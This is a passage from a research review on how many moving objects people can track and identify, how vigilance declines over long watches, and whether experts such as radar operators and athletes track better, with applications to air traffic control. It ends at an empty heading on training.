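Brain imaging gives some indirect support. Pinto, Scholte and Lamme scanned 17 people while they tracked pictures of faces, buildings or objects. Brain networks for attention and visual recognition were more active when the targets were new on every trial than when they stayed the same. The researchers conclude that recognising an object takes effort beyond attending to its location. However, the runs with familiar targets were nearly three times as long, so general practice at the task could account for part of the difference.

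### Refreshing one object at a time

Oksama and Hyönä (2008), in *Dynamic binding of identity and location information*, proposed an explanation for the lower limit on identities, the Model of Multiple Identity Tracking, or MOMIT. In this model, people can follow several positions at once but can update only one identity at a time. It works as follows:

1. The visual system picks up the positions of four or five objects together, without their identities.
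2. The person attends to one of these objects, recognises it, and links its identity to its current position.
3. A short-term memory store with limited room, called the episodic buffer, holds the link.
4. Attention moves to the next target and repeats the process, cycling through all of them.
5. The other objects keep moving in the meantime, so their stored positions become less accurate. If attention takes too long to return to an object, the person loses the link and no longer knows which object it is.

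Familiar objects need less effort at the second step because long-term memory helps people recognise them. Consistent with this, Pinto, Howe and colleagues (2010) found in *The more often you see an object, the easier it becomes* that repeated exposure to an object makes it easier to track.

The error grows with both the number of targets and their speed. If each visit takes *t* seconds and there are *n* targets, attention returns to each one every *n* × *t* seconds. A target moving at speed *v* travels *v* × *n* × *t* in that time, so doubling either the number of targets or their speed doubles the distance. In one experiment, people's eyes visited about 1.1 targets per second during identity tracking. At that rate, a round of four targets takes 3.6 seconds, in which even a slow target, at 2.6 degrees per second, moves more than nine degrees. Another object would often be nearer to the stored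 position by then, so people must either follow the positions continuously between visits or move their attention faster than their eyes.

The error is much smaller on a radar display. On the display described in the previous section, an airliner moves about 0.02 degrees per second. A controller who looked at twelve aircraft in turn at the same rate would return to each after 11 seconds, when it had moved a fifth of a degree. The interval would probably be longer in practice, because reading a label takes longer than recognising a cartoon animal.

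### Where people look

The model predicts that people who have to know identities will look from target to target, and most of the evidence supports this. Hyönä, Li and Oksama (2019) review the experiments, many of them their own, in *Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking*. In one, twelve people tracked either identical drawings of a lobster or drawings of different objects. With the lobsters, they looked at targets 24% of the time and at blank space 48% of the time, perhaps to watch the group as a whole. With different objects, they looked at targets 52% of the time and moved their eyes to a target twice as often.

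People look at some targets more often than others. When the targets were rings with gaps in different places, people looked more often, and more briefly, at two rings that resembled each other than at a third that was easy to tell apart. Their accuracy in identifying a target fell steadily as the time since they had last looked at it increased. The model predicts this, but losing a target may also cause some of the longer gaps between looks, since a person who has lost a target doesn't know where to look for it.

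Hudson, Howe and Little's *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* (2012) tested another prediction: if one process visits the targets in turn, people should do equally well whether the targets are all in one hemifield or spread across both. Twenty-five people followed coloured discs and then answered two questions about which colour was where, with a 25% chance of guessing both correctly. They got both right on 77% of trials with two targets, 61% with four targets spread across both hemifields, and 54% with four in one hemifield. The advantage of using both hemifields was smaller than in position tracking, but the strictly serial model predicts no advantage.

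Li, Oksama and Hyönä revised the model in 2019. *Exploring the effectiveness of auditory, visual, and audio-visual sensory cues* describes the revised version as more serial when telling the targets apart requires fine detail, and more parallel when it does not. The evidence came from a display linked to an eye tracker, which could hide objects behind identical placeholders depending on where the person was looking. The scores show how often people knew where a target was:

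| Targets | All objects visible | Only the object being looked at visible | All visible except the one being looked at | None visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 69.3% | 69.5% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Line drawings | 89% | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| Coloured discs (four targets) | 86.3% | 77.6% | 84.5% | 71.7% |

When the objects were faces, seeing the others in peripheral vision added nothing, so people seem to have updated one face at a time. With coloured discs, peripheral vision was almost enough on its own. An aircraft's call sign is more like a face than a coloured disc, because a person has to look directly at it to read it.

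The right-hand column shows that people can keep track of many identities from memory alone. Wu and Wolfe (2018) hid cartoon animals behind placeholders during the motion and asked twelve people about either their positions or their identities. People scored 90% on positions and 86% on identities. They moved their eyes in broadly similar ways in both tasks, although they looked at targets somewhat more when they needed the identities. Wu and Wolfe concluded that people can track identities without refreshing each object by looking at it. Their result supports this, but the table suggests that looking helps when the details are fine.

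### Finding an aircraft by its call sign

*The Predictive utility of the model of multiple identity tracking* (Hope, 2009) tested whether the model could predict performance on a task closer to air traffic control. People tracked moving strings of three letters and three numbers, like call signs, for 20 seconds, and Hope then measured how long they took to find a particular one. The number of objects significantly affected search time, and larger changes of direction had a marginal effect. A formula derived from the model fitted the times well. But search time would also depend on the number of objects if people remembered nothing and checked the labels one by one, so the fit is only modest evidence for the model. The test also lasted only seconds, so we can infer little from it about a controller who has been watching the same aircraft for ten minutes.

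In *Multiple Identity Tracking and Motion Extrapolation*, Buck and Rantanen measured more directly what people remembered. Ten students watched five aircraft symbols with call signs for seven seconds. A display of altitude and speed then covered the screen for two or four seconds, and the students had to say whether one of the readings was safe, as a pilot might when glancing away from a traffic display. When the aircraft reappeared, black boxes hid the call signs, and the students had to find a named aircraft by moving the cursor over the symbols to reveal their call signs.

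The students found the right aircraft on their first try in 54% of trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing. By the event-monitoring formula, (*K* + 1)/5 for five aircraft, 54% corresponds to knowing 1.7 of them. This was a small pilot study, and having to switch to another task may have made the students forget some of what they knew. The estimate is still close to the range found with cartoon animals.

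Controllers also have to notice how aircraft relate to one another. Landry, Sheridan and Yufik asked 14 people without air traffic control experience to find the pairs among 14 moving targets that would come into conflict. They missed many. Their eye movements had grouped the two targets together in 50% of the conflicts they detected, compared with 30% of those they missed.

### Noticing changes and surprises

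People can track an object without noticing everything that happens to it. Horowitz and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which people could report the direction and speed of the targets they had been following, but not of the distractors. Once the objects' colours or shapes were covered, people could not reliably report those features, even for targets.

Vater and colleagues found a similar difference for changes during the motion. While people followed four squares, one of the targets either stopped or turned into a diamond for half a second, about 15 degrees from where they were looking. They noticed the stops more often and more quickly than the changes of shape. In a later experiment, people missed more changes at 15 to 20 degrees from the centre of the group than at 5 to 10. They were also less likely to notice a stop when they moved their eyes towards a target that was about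 to hit the edge of the screen, probably because vision is poor during eye movements. An operator watching a monitoring display may therefore notice a symbol stopping more readily than a change in the number beside it.

Events that involve none of the targets are even easier to miss. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. When a person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene, about half the viewers did not report it, an effect called inattentional blindness. Counting passes is not a standard tracking task, but it also requires people to follow some moving things and ignore others. The effect largely disappears when people know that the extra object matters. Operators are somewhere between viewers who expect nothing unusual and viewers who know what to look for, because they know that something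 may go wrong but often not what it will look like.

### How much does "about four" overstate?

Two is a more realistic estimate than four for how many moving objects an operator can both follow and identify without looking them up again. The estimates above run from as low as zero, in Pylyshyn's experiments, to about three. When the objects stayed visibly different as they moved, the lowest was a little over one. Even these experiments tested less than a controller needs to know, because a zebra remains a zebra throughout the trial, while an aircraft's altitude, heading and instructions change. Remembering that a symbol is flight 212 is of limited use if the operator last checked its altitude a minute ago.

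An operator who can reread labels does not have to remember everything, and may be able to handle many more than two slow objects. The number depends on how long each check takes and how quickly the information goes out of date. Twelve airliners that move a fraction of a degree between glances may be manageable, while four drones crossing a camera view may not be, especially if they look alike. In both cases, the operator knows the current state of only the few objects checked most recently, and has to keep checking the rest throughout the shift.

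## Does attention weaken as tracking or watching goes on?

People who watch for rare events usually get worse at it within half an hour, and sometimes within ten minutes. It is less clear whether they also get worse at following moving objects, because most tracking trials last only about ten seconds and longer trials are harder for reasons unrelated to tiring attention.

### Longer tracking trials

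In *Is multiple object tracking carried out automatically by an early vision mechanism*, Oksama and Hyönä (2004) found that people tracked less accurately when they had to track for longer or follow more targets. People who did better on tests of spatial memory and attention switching also tracked better. Oksama and Hyönä argued from these results that tracking takes effort and does not rely on the automatic pointers Pylyshyn had proposed.

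Accuracy can fall over time even if attention does not weaken, because targets lost among identical discs usually stay lost. Suppose people lose a tenth of their remaining targets in every ten seconds of motion. They will have 90% of the targets after ten seconds, 53% after a minute (0.9⁶) and about 0.2% after ten minutes (0.9⁶⁰), even though their attention is as good at the end as at the start. To show that attention weakens, an experimenter would have to find that people lose their remaining targets at a faster rate later on. A longer trial also gives the discs more chances to meet, which is why Franconeri's laboratory and Holcombe and Chen kept the distance travelled constant.

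*Multiple object tracking as a measure of sustained attention* (Perelmiter, Tullo and colleagues, 2024) tested 61 adults on trials of 5, 8, 11 and 15 seconds. People who scored higher on a test of reasoning tracked better at every length, and the link was strongest at eight seconds. These results can help researchers choose a trial length, but 15 seconds is short compared with an operator's watch.

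In most jobs, the objects that need attention also change, as when aircraft enter and leave a controller's airspace. *Applying the multiple object juggling task to measure the attention of athletes* describes a 2007 study in which Wolfe, Place and Horowitz imitated this with a tracking task they called multiple object juggling. Twelve people followed two to four targets. In one condition, the targets stayed the same throughout. In another, the experimenters marked new targets after the objects had started to move, and in a third they also dropped some. People scored above 85% in all three conditions, with no reliable difference between them. Adding and dropping targets therefore seems to have little effect on tracking, at least with four or fewer, and an operator who can do this need not follow any one object for a whole shift.

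### Half an hour of moving dots

Evidence on tracking that lasts tens of minutes is thin. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, used a task close to this, in which dots moved from the edges of a screen towards a fixed object in the centre. Each dot had a visible path that turned away at a right angle before reaching the object, and the dot was due to turn about 1.2 seconds after it appeared. If a dot of the relevant colour failed to turn, participants had to press a button before it hit the object. They could ignore dots of the other colour.

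Participants did this for about 30 minutes in each of two conditions, in blocks of 110 seconds. Each block contained 32 dots of the relevant colour, of which 16 failed to turn in one condition and two in the other. In the first block, people missed 29% of the failures when failures were common and 40% when they were rare. When failures were common, people improved over the first five blocks and then missed about 17%. When failures were rare, people missed more over time, reaching 76% in the last block. They also responded more slowly to the failures they did catch.

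The final figure is imprecise because each person saw only two failures in that block, but performance in the two conditions clearly changed in opposite directions. People got worse when failures were rare, not simply from watching moving objects for half an hour. The experiment is weaker evidence about tracking, because the paths were visible and no dot needed attention for more than a second or two.

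### Mackworth's clock

Psychologists call this fall in detections, or rise in response times, the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of it in the 1940s to find out how long airborne radar operators should work without a break.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, taking one equal step a second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

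People missed many more of the clock's skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed at that lower level for the rest of the watch. Those who had a break recovered completely. In another condition, people watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth also told some participants to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone, but this made no difference.

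Other laboratories found the same pattern with different starting points. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one case and 120 minutes in the other.

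### More cautious or less able?

Someone who misses more events as a watch goes on may have become worse at telling events from non-events, or may be just as good at it but want more evidence before pressing the button. Using signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted in the 1950s, researchers can distinguish these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as detections.

The theory assumes that everything a person sees produces an impression of some strength. Events produce stronger impressions on average than non-events, but both vary, so the two bell-shaped curves overlap. The person reports an event whenever the impression is stronger than a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If *H* is the proportion of events the person reports and *F* the proportion of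 non-events the person mistakes for events, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A common measure of the criterion is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

It is zero when the person is as likely to miss an event as to raise a false alarm, and positive when the person leans towards not reporting events.

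Suppose that during a watch, a person's hits fall from 80% to 65% and false alarms fall from 5% to 2%. At the start, *d*′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.49. At the end, it is 0.39 − (−2.05), or about 2.44. The person misses many more events by the end but is hardly any worse at telling events from non-events. The criterion has risen from 0.40 to 0.83, so the person has become more cautious about reporting an event.

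The same fall in hits can come about in other ways:

| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Later, if the person is more cautious | 65% | 2% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Later, if the person is less able to tell events apart | 65% | 12% | 1.57 | 0.40 |
| Later, if the person stops attending 19% of the time | 65% | 4% | 2.13 | 0.68 |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. A person who stops attending for a while makes no correct detections and no false alarms during that time. The formulas count this as partly lower sensitivity and partly greater caution, even though the person was as able and willing to respond as before whenever they were paying attention. Klein and Feltmate make the same point about experiments in general.

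### Sixty years of disagreement

In 1963, two teams used the new theory and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become more cautious during a watch. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that *d*′ fell. In 1977, John Swets reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory and mostly agreed with Broadbent and Gregory. Observers nearly always became more cautious, and when *d*′ fell significantly, it fell by around 20%.

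In contrast, a larger 1995 analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 conditions from 42 studies. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.73 times the statistical error within each study.

Thomson and colleagues replied in 2016 that many of these falls in sensitivity may be illusions. Observers in vigilance experiments make very few false alarms, and once the rate is close to zero, experimenters can't detect a further drop. For example, if an observer with a *d*′ of 3.5 becomes more cautious, and their hits fall from 80% to 65% for that reason alone, their false alarm rate should drop from 0.4% to 0.1%. In 100 non-events, the experimenter will most likely count no false alarms both times, conclude that only hits have changed, and calculate a loss of sensitivity of nearly half a unit.

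Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. The other words were all everyday objects for one group, but for the second group some were creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to mistake for targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the experimenters counted every word, but when they compared the four-legged animals only with the similar creatures, people had become more cautious and no less sensitive. A large experiment by Luna and colleagues supports this, since sensitivity fell only among participants who had started with almost no false alarms.

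More recent experiments avoid the problem by varying how strong the signal is. People who have become less sensitive should have the most trouble with faint signals, while people who sometimes stop attending will miss even the most obvious ones. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found a loss of sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied it to Luna's data, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses. A 2026 paper by McCarley, Yamani and three colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*, found changes in "bias, lapse rate, and guess rate, but not sensitivity", according to its title.

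Caution and lapses of attention are now better supported than a loss of sensitivity, though Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity may still fall in some kinds of watch. The difference matters because a clearer display will help an operator who can no longer tell a fault from normal running, but will do little for one who is thinking about something else.

### When caution is reasonable

People's caution about reporting signals may partly be a sensible response to how rare signals are. Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun varied the proportion of signals from 2% to 36% in 1969 and found that people made more correct and more false reports when signals were common. As the watch went on, *d*′ didn't change, but people became slightly more cautious, especially when signals were rare. In 1978, Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and argued that people start by expecting too many signals, then report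 fewer as they learn the true rate.

The effect can be large even for a rational observer. Someone with a *d*′ of 2.5 who wants to make as few errors as possible should set *c* at ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′, where *p* is the proportion of items that are events. If 36% are events, the best criterion is 0.23 and the observer will catch 85% of them. If 2% are events, the best criterion is 1.56 and the observer will catch only 38%. This assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm, which is seldom true when a machine is failing. Operators who become cautious because failures are rare may therefore minimise their total errors but miss more failures, which are usually the more serious errors.

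### What makes the decline larger

People are more likely to lose sensitivity when non-events come faster. In a 1965 experiment by Jane Mackworth, people watched for flashes that were slightly brighter than the rest. Their sensitivity (*d*′) fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

Memory also seems to matter. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman compared sounds that people could judge on their own, such as a tone hidden in a burst of noise, with sounds that they had to compare with a remembered standard, such as a tone slightly louder than usual. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. People became more cautious in all four combinations, but *d*′ fell only when they had to use memory and the sounds came at the faster rate.

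Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, question whether memory is the cause. They suspected that judgments from memory take longer, so more of them miss the deadline as people slow down. They analysed data from 57 students who watched pairs of coloured letters for 40 minutes, with a new pair every two seconds and 40 critical pairs in total. Before the watch, the experimenters adjusted how long the letters stayed on the screen for each person. Performance on the two versions of the task declined differently only when the analysis counted slow responses as misses. An operator who has to respond within a few seconds may therefore show a decrement that wouldn't appear with more time.

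Detection also declines more steeply when signals are weak. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fifth of the stimuli were targets. After ten minutes, detection had fallen from 97% to 93% for high-contrast targets and from 95% to 83% for low-contrast targets. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay visible, presumably because a person who looks away can still find the signal on looking back.

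The timing of the decline also varies. Mackworth saw one after half an hour, but researchers can now produce one within minutes by making the task harder. Shalev considers it an open question whether these quick declines are the same phenomenon as the slower one. Some people show no decline, and some tasks produce none. Hemmerich and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, note that the decline may be easier to see in a group average than in an individual.

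### Why does it happen?

Resource theory holds that constant attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the person can replenish it. Its supporters point out that people find these seemingly easy tasks demanding, and that performance often declines more steeply when events come quickly or the task requires memory. Gartenberg and colleagues' result weakens the argument about memory. Mackworth's telephone call is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because encouragement should not refill a depleted supply, though it might persuade people to use what was left.

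A competing explanation is that attention drifts to other thoughts. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) had 310 students press a key for every digit except 3 during a ten-minute online task. The task paused 15 times for them to rate how focused they had been, from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Between the first and last thirds of the task, their accuracy score fell by about 7% and their mind-wandering ratings rose by 26%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (*r* = −0.48).

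That correlation doesn't show which came first, because people who notice themselves failing may then lose interest. The average rating rose only from about 1.4 to 1.8, so most people still said they were largely on task. The task also has people press a key for almost every digit, whereas someone supervising an automated system mostly waits for something to go wrong. Klein and Feltmate report doubts about whether this task measures vigilance at all, because its digits are so easy to tell apart.

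A related account holds that people choose to attend less over time, because staying with a dull task means giving up something more interesting and that sacrifice seems larger as time passes. Drody, Pereira and colleagues (*Inattention over time-on-task*, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 166 students watched a stream of letters for about 20 minutes and pressed a key when a letter repeated. They could also switch on an unrelated video at any time. The experimenters told half of the students that they could leave early if they did well. Those students kept the video on for a median of 15 trials out of 468, compared with about 212 for the others. Their use of the video also rose more slowly during the task, and their performance fell less.

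In an earlier experiment by the same group, the proportion of people watching the video rose from about 18% to 37%. If mental resources were simply running out, people should have become less inclined to take on a second activity. Drody and colleagues therefore favour choice as the explanation, and their later experiment is the best evidence here because they changed people's motivation rather than only measuring it. But motivation slowed the decline without removing it, so something besides choice may also be involved.

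Underload theories assume the opposite of resource theory, that these tasks demand too little. On this view, boredom lowers arousal, and the person withdraws attention or responds out of habit. According to Klein and Feltmate, caffeine and other stimulants reverse the decline in ageing rats, and caffeine reduces it in jumping spiders, where mind-wandering is an unlikely cause. The drug results support a role for arousal, but drugs that raise arousal might reduce the decline whatever its cause.

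Theories based on lapses describe the failure itself more closely. Gartenberg and colleagues propose that interruptions lasting tens of milliseconds become more frequent as the watch continues, and that one or two slow the person down while several in a row cause a miss. Their eye-tracking data fit this proposal. As time passed, people took longer to move from one letter to the next and longer still to respond after seeing both, whether or not the task required memory.

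Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues looked for such failures in the brain. They recorded magnetic fields around participants' heads and trained a computer to estimate from them how far a dot was from the centre. The computer did this less well on trials that ended in a miss. Its predictions of whether a person would catch a failure were correct 59% of the time when the dot had been visible for only 80 milliseconds, and 65% of the time as the dot approached the centre, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are too unreliable for an alarm that warns a drowsy operator, but they suggest that many misses begin before the person should act.

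Some theories combine these ideas. According to the resource-control account, the ability to keep attention on the task is depleted, and attention then drifts to other thoughts. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to distinguish between the main explanations by giving people two tasks at once. Across two experiments, 123 participants responded to some stimuli and withheld responses to others while following a single moving target in a driving simulator. The dual task lasted about 12 minutes.

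If overload causes the decline, performance should fall most when stimuli come quickly. If underload does, it should fall most when they come slowly. If people are choosing where to put their effort, one task might improve while the other gets worse. Rann and Almor found that performance on different measures began to decline at different times, especially when targets came faster, and concluded that all three explanations play a part. They may be right, but a theory that combines all three can fit almost any pattern, so the experiment rules out little. Klein and Feltmate also expect several causes to work together, and Lupiáñez and colleagues call for models that combine them.

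### Do simple tasks exaggerate the problem?

Critics have argued since the 1960s that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. Few jobs resemble watching Mackworth's clock, a task in which the signals were brief and hard to see and nothing else happened. A radar operator has a varied display to scan, and a warning on it may remain visible until someone responds.

Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, described evidence for and against a decline in attention over time. Elliott wrote in 1960 that close simulations of radar and sonar watches never produced the classic decline, and that two-hour watches usually showed no fatigue effect. Adams and colleagues asked people to watch displays of 6 or 36 symbols for three hours and press a button when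 a particular symbol appeared. With either display, people rarely missed the symbol, and by the end they took only about a second longer to respond.

Howell and colleagues found a larger effect. Their participants watched up to 32 symbols for 100 minutes and reported whenever one appeared or disappeared, so they had to remember what had been there before. With 32 symbols and 36 changes an hour, the average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds, and the longest responses rose from 24 to 46 seconds. At 90 changes an hour, performance did not decline.

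Thackray and colleagues tested 48 male students on a simulated air traffic control screen with 4, 8 or 16 labelled aircraft. Ten times every half-hour, the altitude on one label changed to 999, which the students had learned to treat as a malfunction that the computer had not detected. They had up to a minute to respond. Over two hours, the students missed one of the 1,920 malfunctions. Response times averaged 2.5 seconds for students with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds for those with 8 and 7.6 seconds for those with 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft slowed down over the two hours.

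The pattern fits the idea that people reread labels one at a time. If a person checks *n* labels in a steady round, as in identity tracking, and spends *t* seconds on each, a change waits *n* × *t*/2 seconds on average before the person sees it. The average response times for 8 and 16 aircraft both give a *t* of a little over 0.9 seconds, so a full round of 16 takes about 15 seconds. With 16 aircraft, the longest responses averaged 17 seconds in the first half-hour, or slightly more than one round. In the last half-hour they averaged 23 seconds, so the student had probably passed over the label at least once or stopped scanning for a while. The shortest responses did not change reliably, so attention seems to have failed only now and then.

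Only the students with 16 aircraft slowed down, but heart rate, skin conductance and ratings of boredom changed by similar amounts in all three groups. Differences in arousal therefore can't easily explain the slowing, though these measures may have been too crude to detect them. Students with 16 aircraft closed their eyes slightly more often, but for only 2.4 seconds on average, too short to account for the delays.

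These results partly support the critics. People can watch a few clearly labelled objects for two hours without getting worse if the signals stay on the screen. A decline is more likely when the display is crowded or the task requires memory, and it then appears as slower responses instead of missed signals. Slower responses may still be serious, because two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second. They get 1.5 miles closer in six extra seconds, and 5.75 miles closer during a 23-second response, which exceeds the minimum separation of five miles.

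Researchers can't settle the dispute just by making performance on the laboratory task easier to measure. People who wait a long time for something rare seldom respond at all, so they make few false alarms. Jerison recalled in 1977 that Don Norman had suggested changing vigilance experiments to produce more false alarms, because analysis using signal detection theory requires them. Jerison objected that this might remove the features that made the task a test of vigilance.

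The realistic simulations have a similar problem. Thackray's students saw a malfunction every three minutes on average, and Adams's participants had a signal every five. The operator of a reliable system may wait weeks for a failure, and by then will have learned that the machine usually works, which is a separate reason for missing it.

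## Do experts track better, and does training help?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students, but people who supervise machines for a living have often done it for years. They may be able to follow more objects than students, or keep watching for longer. Experts often score higher on tracking tests, though the advantage is modest and appears mainly on hard displays. It is less clear whether practice produced the advantage or good trackers are more likely to become experts.

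### Radar operators

Pearson, McGeorge and colleagues (2004), in *Attention and expertise in multiple target tracking*, compared professional radar operators with undergraduates. Participants picked out a set of targets, followed them as they moved at random among distractors, and then responded to a probe. They did this first on its own and then while sorting digits into categories. The digits started before half of the participants had picked out the targets, and afterwards for the rest.

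The timing of the digits helps show which parts of the task need attention. Digits that start early compete with both picking out the targets and following them, while late digits compete only with following. If early digits do more harm, picking out the targets must use some of the attention that the digits also need.

The radar operators did better than the students in every condition. Both groups needed attention to follow the targets, but only the students seemed to need it to pick the targets out. Years of radar work may make that step automatic. *Visual tracking assessment in a soccer-specific virtual environment* reports that the experimenters attributed the operators' advantage to attentional strategies that had become automatic.

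Such a skill would help in a control room, where new aircraft keep appearing while the operator is busy with something else, but tracking would still take effort. According to *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool*, people track less well during a phone conversation, though not when they only listen. The radar operators also needed attention for tracking, so a conversation would probably impair their tracking too.

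The experiment can't show where the operators' advantage came from. They probably differed from the undergraduates in age as well as experience, and they had passed whatever selection their employers used. The finding about picking out targets also depends on comparing different people, because each participant had either early digits or late ones.

### Athletes

Basketball players have to follow the ball, their teammates and their opponents at the same time, so researchers have often used team sports to study expertise in tracking. *Influence of sports expertise level on attention in multiple object tracking* (Qiu, Pi and colleagues, 2018) tested 22 elite basketball players, 20 intermediate players and 23 non-athletes, all of them young men. The elite players had trained for an average of 14.5 hours a week over 6.7 years. If both groups of players trained all year round, the elite players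 had trained for about 5,000 hours and the intermediate players, who were physical education students, for just under 1,000.

Each participant followed two, three or four targets among ten discs that moved at 6.9 degrees per second for eight seconds. A number of discs equal to the number of targets then turned green, and the participant had to say how many of the green discs were targets.

| Targets | Elite players | Intermediate players | Non-athletes |
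|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 85.2% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Three | 66.5% | 54.6% | 57.4% |
| Four | 54.2% | 38.3% | 42.6% |

The scores are low partly because participants had to give the exact number, so losing one target could make the answer wrong. The elite players did significantly better than both other groups with three or four targets, but the three groups did not differ reliably with two. The intermediate players were never reliably better than the non-athletes, and their average was slightly lower with three or four targets.

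Qiu and colleagues suggest that tracking two targets left everyone with spare attention. This fits the earlier finding that easy displays don't separate good trackers from poor ones. *Performance of clay pigeon shooters in multiple object tracking* reports the same pattern in another sport, with professional shooters tracking better than amateurs when they had four to six targets, but not when they had two or three.

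Some comparisons have found no advantage at all. Memmert, Simons and Grimme reported in 2009 that team athletes, athletes from individual sports and novices tracked about equally well. Later researchers have explained this result in different ways:

- Qiu and colleagues think that the task, with three targets among seven objects, was too easy.
- Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the roles of working memory and visual attention*, point out that participants could choose a comfortable speed. If better trackers chose faster speeds, their scores would not show that they were better.
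- Mackenzie, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Peak occipital alpha frequency*, note that the novices could have had up to two years of sporting experience. If any sport improves attention, all three groups may have benefited.

The last explanation fits poorly with other results. Qiu's intermediate players had trained for nearly three years and were no better than people who did no sport. Harris and colleagues compared students who played soccer or rugby with students who rowed, swam or ran, and the soccer and rugby players still tracked better. The other two explanations are more plausible because, under both, the task did not push people to their limits.

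The same problem may affect a more recent null result. *Applying the multiple object juggling task to measure the attention of athletes* compared 20 female soccer players with 20 students who did not play. With four slow targets that stayed the same throughout, participants averaged 94% and the groups did not differ. The players were about eight percentage points better when the experimenters marked new targets and cancelled old ones during the motion, which is closer to what happens in a match or a control room. However, the evidence that the players' advantage depended on the type of trial was only marginal (*p* = 0.06).

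Wolfe and colleagues had found that people can add and drop targets with little loss in performance, but participants in this experiment scored about ten points lower when the set of targets changed. This happened even though the objects moved at 5 degrees per second, compared with 12 in Wolfe's experiment, which might have been expected to make changes easier to handle. An operator who has to keep revising which objects matter may therefore do worse than Wolfe's result suggests.

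The advantage of expertise is small in terms of the number of objects tracked. In the first experiment by Harris and colleagues, 31 students followed two to four of eight discs for five seconds and then clicked on the targets. With four targets, team players, who had more than five years of regular team sport, averaged 88% correct across the three speeds, and the others averaged 81%. After the correction for clicking given earlier, these scores correspond to about 3.5 and 3.0 targets, a difference of about half a disc.

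### Practice or selection?

Comparisons between experts and novices can't show that practice improves tracking. Huettermann (2014), in *The Size and Shape of the Attentional Spotlight Varies*, describes this problem for a related ability, the breadth of attention. Athletes may have broader attention because they train, people with broader attention may be more likely to succeed at sport, or a third factor may contribute to both.

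Selection alone could produce a large gap. Suppose a basketball team takes the best tenth of the people who try out, and the qualities it selects for have a correlation of 0.5 with tracking ability. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the new players would track about 0.9 standard deviations (0.5 × 1.75) better than average before their first training session. Qiu's elite players were about 0.8 standard deviations ahead of the non-athletes with three targets and 1.0 ahead with four. The true correlation is probably weaker than 0.5, but it could still explain part of the gap.

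Selection would also explain why only the elite players were better. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the benefits of sport carry over to tracking only after extensive training, but the players who had trained most had also been selected for the best team. The researchers say that finding out how much training it takes would require following the same people over time.

Other findings make it less likely that practice fully explains experts' advantage. Clay shooters rarely have to follow several targets at once in training, yet the professionals had the same kind of advantage as the basketball players. *Cortical network modulations associated with prolonged training of the multiple object-tracking task* notes that the aviation recruits tested by Oksama and Hyönä tracked more objects on average than students usually do. The paper attributes this to long experience with visual and spatial tasks.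 But recruits are at the start of their careers, so selection or earlier hobbies may be just as important.

Mackenzie and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the brain by comparing 26 people who played sport competitively with 21 who did not. They recorded each person's alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity that repeats about ten times a second over the back of the head. The sporting group tracked better and had faster alpha rhythms, and people with faster rhythms tended to track better. If the brain samples the scene once per cycle, a faster rhythm would give more frequent updates about where objects are.

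This doesn't separate practice from selection either, because sport might speed up the rhythm or people with a faster rhythm might be better at sport. An earlier study by Howard and colleagues also found the opposite, that people with slower rhythms located tracked objects more accurately. To find out whether practice improves tracking, researchers have to train people who would not otherwise have practised.

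### Training people to track

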